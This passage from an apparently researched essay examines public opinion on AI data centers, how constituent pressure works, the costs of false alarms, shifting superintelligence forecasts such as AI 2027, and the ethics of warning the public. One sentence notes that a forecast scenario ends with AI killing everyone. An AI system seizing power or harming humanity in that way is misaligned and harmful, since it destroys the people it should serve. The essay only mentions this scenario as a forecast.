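Gallup's 30% compares with 47% who said the same about the situation in Iran, one of voters' top three issues in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). In the NBC exit poll, around nine in ten voters called government corruption and the cost of living crucial or major factors.

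Much of the 56% probably comes from the way NBC asked the question. TrueDot, a polling firm, asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centers had influenced them. OpenAI paid for the survey and presumably preferred a low number, but the 24-point gap is hard to dismiss because respondents were randomly assigned.

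Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) takes the exit polls at face value, while Lundry says the election was about the cost of living, with data centers as the part voters could see. TrueDot's experiment supports Lundry's view. Still, even a third of voters is a lot for an issue that 3% rank first, and politicians noticed. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) found candidates in both parties running ads against data centers.

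PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control. But it was a bad year for Republicans generally, with Trump's approval between 32% and 36% in the polls that EconoTimes cited before the election. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area and still voted for Republicans.

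Local ballots are much better evidence, because voters could decide on data centers without changing parties. Lundry counted 47 local measures in ten states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Almost the same share of people opposed a nearby data center in the polls. When people could act on their opinion by voting, nearly all of them seem to have done so.

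Support for restrictions also varied by type of measure. It averaged 79% in votes on a specific project, such as the rezoning of farmland in Wilmington, Ohio, but only 51% in five votes on procedures, such as whether large developments should need a citywide vote. Five votes in different towns are weak evidence, and one of them, in Harwood, North Dakota, lowers the average by itself. But most AI safety proposals are also procedural, such as audits and incident reports, and voters may be just as unenthusiastic about them.

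### Whether this has anything to do with superintelligence

Some evidence suggests that people oppose data centers because they dislike AI. Only 8% of opponents know of a data center near their home, according to a poll by the consultancy Milltown Partners in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition* (2026) reports that people's views of AI and big technology companies predicted opposition to data centers better than how close they lived to one. Seb Wride of the research firm Public First, which surveyed 2,007 adults for ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), concluded that the opposition reflects growing concern about AI in general.

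Dislike of AI can help explain who opposes data centers, but not why opposition grew. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition rose by 12 points in about four months, while views of AI's effect on the country and demand for regulation didn't change. Heavy users of AI were much more hopeful about it than people who never used it, yet 60% of heavy users opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of nonusers.

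When pollsters ask people why they oppose data centers, AI comes well down the list. Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows* reports a Gallup survey in which half of opponents mentioned resources such as water and energy, 22% mentioned quality of life and about a fifth mentioned costs. In TrueDot's survey, 23% of voters worried most about electricity bills and 15% about harms from AI, a category that could include anything from lost jobs to extinction. People may not know their own reasons, and someone who dislikes AI might mention water because it sounds more respectable. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* makes roughly that argument.

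A Stockton University poll that Lundry describes found New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, but 65% opposed one in their own town. A superintelligence would be no safer if it were built farther away, so fear of extinction can't account for the extra 25 points of opposition.

The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) also suggests that most opposition to local data centers does not come from fear of superintelligence. It asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would win their support, and the median answer was $10,000. Few people would accept that for a building they thought might help to kill their family, although they might if they expected the company to build it anyway. Most people in the survey said AI development had influenced their judgment, but most said the same about nearly every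 factor listed. The words opponents used most were "water", "resources" and "environment".

One result from the AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that AI safety matters to some opponents of local data centers. Perhaps a fifth of voters would give up a ban on the centers in exchange for AI safety rules, though some of these voters may just like a compromise.

The blogger Andy Masley argues that the backlash against data centers has little to do with AI safety, and that movements hoping to use it shouldn't assume secret motives are behind it. This evidence supports his advice. Data centers do have an advantage as a cause over most near-term harms, because companies need enormous computing power to train AI, and a national moratorium would slow them down whatever its supporters' motives. But a company can answer complaints about electricity by paying for its own power plant, or it can build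 in another state or country. Either would satisfy most of its opponents without making a superintelligence any easier to control.

### Petitions, calls and public meetings

Petitions about AI have rarely achieved their goals. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter for a six-month pause, but no major AI company paused. Signatures are easy to collect from people who already agree, and a member of Congress can't use a worldwide list to judge opinion in their own district.

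Contact from constituents has a better record, and researchers have tested it in randomized experiments. In New Hampshire, Daniel Bergan had a campaign group's supporters email some state legislators and not others about a workplace smoking ban. The emails raised support for the bill by about 20 percentage points. In Michigan, Bergan and Richard Cole found that calls about an anti-bullying bill raised support by about 12 percentage points. Both studies involved state legislators and bills that drew fairly little attention. A call to Congress about superintelligence would compete with the AI industry's election spending, so its effect would probably be smaller.

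Calls may work partly because politicians often don't know what voters want. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave randomly chosen New Mexico legislators poll results from their own districts on a spending proposal, and those legislators voted more in line with local opinion than their colleagues did. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found that senior congressional staffers misjudged their constituents' views on several major issues, and staffers with more contact with business groups tended to be further off.

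The staffers may have been closer to the truth on AI. Few of the staffers Punchbowl News surveyed expected AI to be among voters' top issues, and TrueDot's 3% figure suggests they were right about what voters put first. But they could have missed the larger group for whom AI was one reason among several. A district poll would cheaply show a representative how large that group is, and a few hundred letters in constituents' own words would show that some of them care enough to write.

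Opponents of data centers have had more success by going to local government. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an analysis of hundreds of local meetings in which 90% of public comments opposed new projects. People who are content rarely attend zoning hearings, so this overstates opposition in the community, but officials still have to listen to the comments. Caltech (2026) counted at least 88 cancelled projects since 2021 and more than 50 counties with bans, almost all of them short-term. Developers cancelled 25 projects in 2025, up from six in 2024, according to Heatmap News figures that Caltech cites.

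The pressure has reached state governments too. New York and Texas paused permits for large data centers in 2026. Under New York's order, a state department stopped issuing discretionary permits for applications that weren't already complete (NationofChange, *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*, 2026).

Residents in Wilmington only had to collect enough signatures to force a vote, and the developer's deal reportedly collapsed before the vote took place. A county board can refuse a building permit, but it can't control what a company trains in a data center elsewhere. Residents who want limits on superintelligence have to persuade a state legislature or Congress, where a few dozen angry neighbors have much less influence.

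## False alarms, uncertainty and distress

Campaigners who persuade a legislature to act on superintelligence may turn out to be wrong about the danger or its timing. Many worry that people who feel fooled by one warning may ignore the next. Most of the evidence on this comes from health and weather warnings, because health agencies and weather forecasters issue far more warnings than AI researchers do.

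### What false alarms cost

In early 1976, a new flu virus infected more than 200 army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, explain why officials felt they couldn't wait for more evidence. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilized eggs and were about to slaughter that season's roosters, which would have delayed production for months.

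President Gerald Ford announced a vaccine for the whole country, and clinics vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. The pandemic never came. Some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, and the government stopped the program in December. Later research estimated the added risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

Sencer and Millar still think it's better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, since Sencer ran the Center for Disease Control at the time and lost his job over the program. Whether their rule holds also depends on the consequences of overreacting. The program had a budget of $137 million, while a long halt to AI development could delay new medicines. They admit that letting a president make the announcement was a mistake, because it made a medical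 decision look political.

According to Discover Magazine's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*, the 1976 vaccination program caused an "enduring public backlash" against flu vaccination. This claim is hard to confirm without surveys from before and after. The share of older Americans who got a flu shot rose from about 30% in 1989 to about two thirds in 1999, partly because Medicare decided to pay for it, so any backlash had limits.

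Researchers measured opinion more closely during the 2009 flu pandemic. That July, the British government published a worst case of 65,000 deaths. By the following spring, officials had counted 457 deaths. *Who is sceptical about emerging public health threats?* describes British surveys in which over two thirds of people thought the media were exaggerating. About half thought people were making too much fuss, and this group was less likely to plan on getting vaccinated. But these surveys were done in the early months, before anyone knew how mild the pandemic would be, so a false alarm can't explain the skepticism.

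*Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* (Bangerter, Krings and colleagues, 2012) surveyed the same 602 Swiss people in spring 2009 and spring 2010, and found that their trust in almost all institutions had fallen. This is closer to what campaigners fear, though three quarters of the people who received the first survey didn't answer both, and trust may have fallen for other reasons. In *Canadian national surveys on pandemic influenza preparations*, 56% said inaccurate information would greatly reduce their trust in the authorities, but 73% said the same about special privileges for the wealthy, so people may forgive a mistake more easily than a warning that seems to benefit someone.

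Tornado research comes closest to measuring the harm from false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. People there had probably become slower to take shelter, although casualty figures don't record how people responded to warnings.

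Forecasters can't solve this by warning less often, because missed tornadoes also reduce trust. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought their warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. Those impressions only partly matched the system's actual record. Separate surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States found no relation between how many warnings people thought were false and the actual number in their county.

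A warning can also be accurate and still look like a false alarm. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 20 dangers a 5% chance, about 19 of them won't happen. Likewise, someone who correctly puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% has a 95% chance of seeming wrong afterward.

### When the precautions work

Successful precautions have the same problem, because a prevented disaster looks like one that was never coming. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and would have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. On January 1, 2000, very little went wrong, and many people decided that the problem had been a hoax or the repairs a waste.

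Some of the danger was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages because of the change to the year 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from a test for Down syndrome. But skeptics pointed out that countries such as Italy had spent far less on repairs and also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs replied that those countries relied less on computers and used software that American companies had already fixed.

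Both sides would have expected the quiet New Year, so it can't settle this argument. Better evidence comes from the faults engineers found in tests and from what happened to the systems nobody repaired. The 1976 flu, by contrast, was a false alarm, because the virus stopped spreading months before anyone got the vaccine.

A law that prevents an AI disaster would probably get as little credit as the computer repairs. Voters would see a product that came out late, and companies would say nothing bad had happened. Campaigners could ask for laws that require companies to publish test results and near misses, so some evidence of the danger remains. They should also say in advance what would make them less worried. Otherwise they could claim any quiet year as a success, and nobody could prove them wrong.

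### A forecast with a year in its title

Campaigners' predictions are easier to check when they include a date. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI then kills everyone.

The forecasters considered the year in the title the most likely one, but they thought a later date was more likely than not. For example, someone who gave 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less would consider 2027 the most likely year, but would still see an 80% chance that it's wrong. The forecasters added a note about this in November 2025, seven months after publication.

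The table shows the dates by which two of them thought there was an even chance of AI matching top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Forecast made in | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
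| January 2026 | end of 2030 | 2035 |

Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* covered the last change, reporting that the forecasters now expected AI to code on its own in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, objected that several outlets had compared the most likely year from the old forecast with a different kind of figure from the new one, and that some had attributed Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo. A reader could easily conclude that the date had slipped by seven years, when Kokotajlo's had moved by less than three and Lifland's by about four. The nonprofit admitted that it hadn't displayed its earlier medians very prominently.

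The forecasts then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, after the evaluator METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. But their subtitle said the "intelligence explosion" would apparently happen "in 2027 After All", which leaves out the same uncertainty they had accused reporters of leaving out.

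People who saw only the headlines would have seen the forecast move from 2027 to 2034 and back to 2027. Nobody seems to have measured whether this affected their trust. The press still covered the forecasters. Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed their next essay in July and called the first one influential, though most of the public has probably never heard of either essay. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters graded their own scenario and found that progress was running at about 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. Their biggest error was about public salience, which did not rise in the survey they had chosen to measure it.

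The closest experiments are about Covid. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner showed Americans different accounts of scientists' projections. Playing down the uncertainty raised support for relying on the science in the short term, but reversals in the projections could cancel that gain or even reduce trust. The effect might be weaker for AI, because Covid projections changed within weeks and people could compare them with actual deaths. Researchers could easily test this by showing everyone the same AI forecast, telling random groups that its date had moved earlier, moved later or stayed the same, and measuring how much each group trusted a new warning.

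### How to say that nobody knows

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that adding a numerical range to a figure slightly reduced people's trust in the number and had little effect on their trust in its source. Saying only that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower reduced both kinds of trust more. Their five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, compared these two approaches with giving a single number. The 5,780 participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. The results are relevant to campaigners, who often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people stop listening.

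Openness can still make people less likely to do what a speaker wants. In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues published experiments in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read about a Covid vaccine. Clear information about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues gave a smaller British sample either a confident or a cautious announcement about a vaccine, then told everyone that the vaccine worked less well than hoped. Trust fell more among those who had read the confident announcement.

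Numbers also help because people interpret words so differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports that people understood and trusted tornado warnings more when the warnings included probabilities.

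But meteorologists can check their probabilities against thousands of past tornadoes, and nobody can do that for superintelligence. A campaigner can honestly describe the risk in two ways, and each leaves something out.

The first option is to report researchers' estimates: "In 2023, half of the AI researchers in a large survey put the chance of extinction, or something about as bad, at 5% or more." This gives listeners a number they can compare with other risks. The sentence leaves out that about 85% of the researchers invited didn't respond, that the answers depended on how the question was worded, and that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting. The 5% is also the median of widely varying answers, and it's three years old.

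The second is to describe the disagreement: "Nobody can calculate this. Some leading researchers think the chance is close to zero, others think it's more likely than not, and nobody has a proven way to control a machine smarter than its makers." This avoids false precision and gives a reason for concern, but it leaves out how many researchers hold each view, so a listener can't tell whether to treat the risk as remote or about even. The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues slightly favor the first version. A speaker with an extra minute could use both.

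### When worry becomes distress

Warnings can also harm people who believe them. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it affected their daily lives. The respondents came from online panels, which miss many poor and rural people in countries such as Nigeria and India, and the survey didn't use a clinical measure of anxiety. In 2022 the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication asked a representative sample of American adults about specific symptoms, and only about one in ten reported feeling anxious about global warming on several of the previous 14 days.

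Some anxious people take action, but many don't. Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) surveyed 12,246 people in 32 countries, many of them students. In 31 of the countries, people with more climate anxiety had worse mental well-being. In 24 countries they did more for the environment in their private lives, but in only 12 did they take part in more activism. These are correlations, so activism may cause some of the anxiety, and people prone to anxiety may also worry more about the climate.

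Surveys about AI mostly measure concern, which people can feel without being distressed. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports a Pew survey from June in which 55% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first majority in that age group. Jobs were a large part of the reason. The American Psychological Association came closer to measuring distress in 2025, when 57% of adults called the rise of AI a significant source of stress, up from 49% the year before. But their stress could be about anything from fake videos to extinction. No representative survey seems to have measured how many people have symptoms of anxiety because they fear superintelligence, so campaigners can't say whether they are harming a few people or many.

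In one case, prosecutors connect fear of AI to violence. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) alleges that on April 10 a 20-year-old threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of an AI company's chief executive, then tried to break into the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. He had written about "our impending extinction", according to the complaint, as reported in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (OPB, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty. In July, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that his lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack.

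One case can't show that warnings cause violence, and someone with psychosis might have fixated on another subject. But the case is still a good reason for campaigners to condemn violence and avoid portraying individual executives as murderers. They can also give frightened people lawful ways to act, which may reduce denial too.

### Alarm, silence and manipulation

Some critics think it's manipulative to frighten the public about superintelligence while experts still disagree. Most listeners can't check the argument, and frightened people tend to think less carefully. A campaigner who picks the scariest story because it tested well takes advantage of this to get support for a policy. Critics might add that the same method would work equally well for a made-up danger.

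Campaigners can reply that silence misleads people too. If researchers who fear a catastrophe say nothing, the public will reasonably assume there is nothing serious to fear. We expect a doctor to mention a 5% chance of cancer before the biopsy, even though the news will frighten the patient and will probably be a false alarm. Experts may also not agree about superintelligence until someone builds it, so a rule against speaking before they agree could rule out any useful warning.

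The reply shows that campaigners needn't wait for consensus, but it doesn't justify every kind of warning. The doctor has test results and will order a biopsy, but no available test can settle whether superintelligence would kill us. So campaigners should give listeners their reasons, in a form a skeptic could examine.

The philosopher Robert Noggle argues that people manipulate others when they try to give them beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulators themselves don't think are appropriate. By that standard, a frightened campaigner who tries to make others equally afraid isn't manipulating them, even if the fear later proves mistaken. But it is manipulation if a campaigner believes the risk is 5% and tries to make an audience feel that it's 90%, even if everything the campaigner says is true.

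Critics and campaigners could accept the same rules for an honest warning. Speakers should give their own estimate and mention that respected researchers disagree. They shouldn't present a worst case as a forecast, and they should announce a revised forecast as prominently as the original. In 2009, many people mistook a worst case of 65,000 swine flu deaths for a forecast. The rules also apply to people who tell the public the danger is overblown. An executive who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and tells the public not to worry misleads them as badly as a campaigner who exaggerates the risk.
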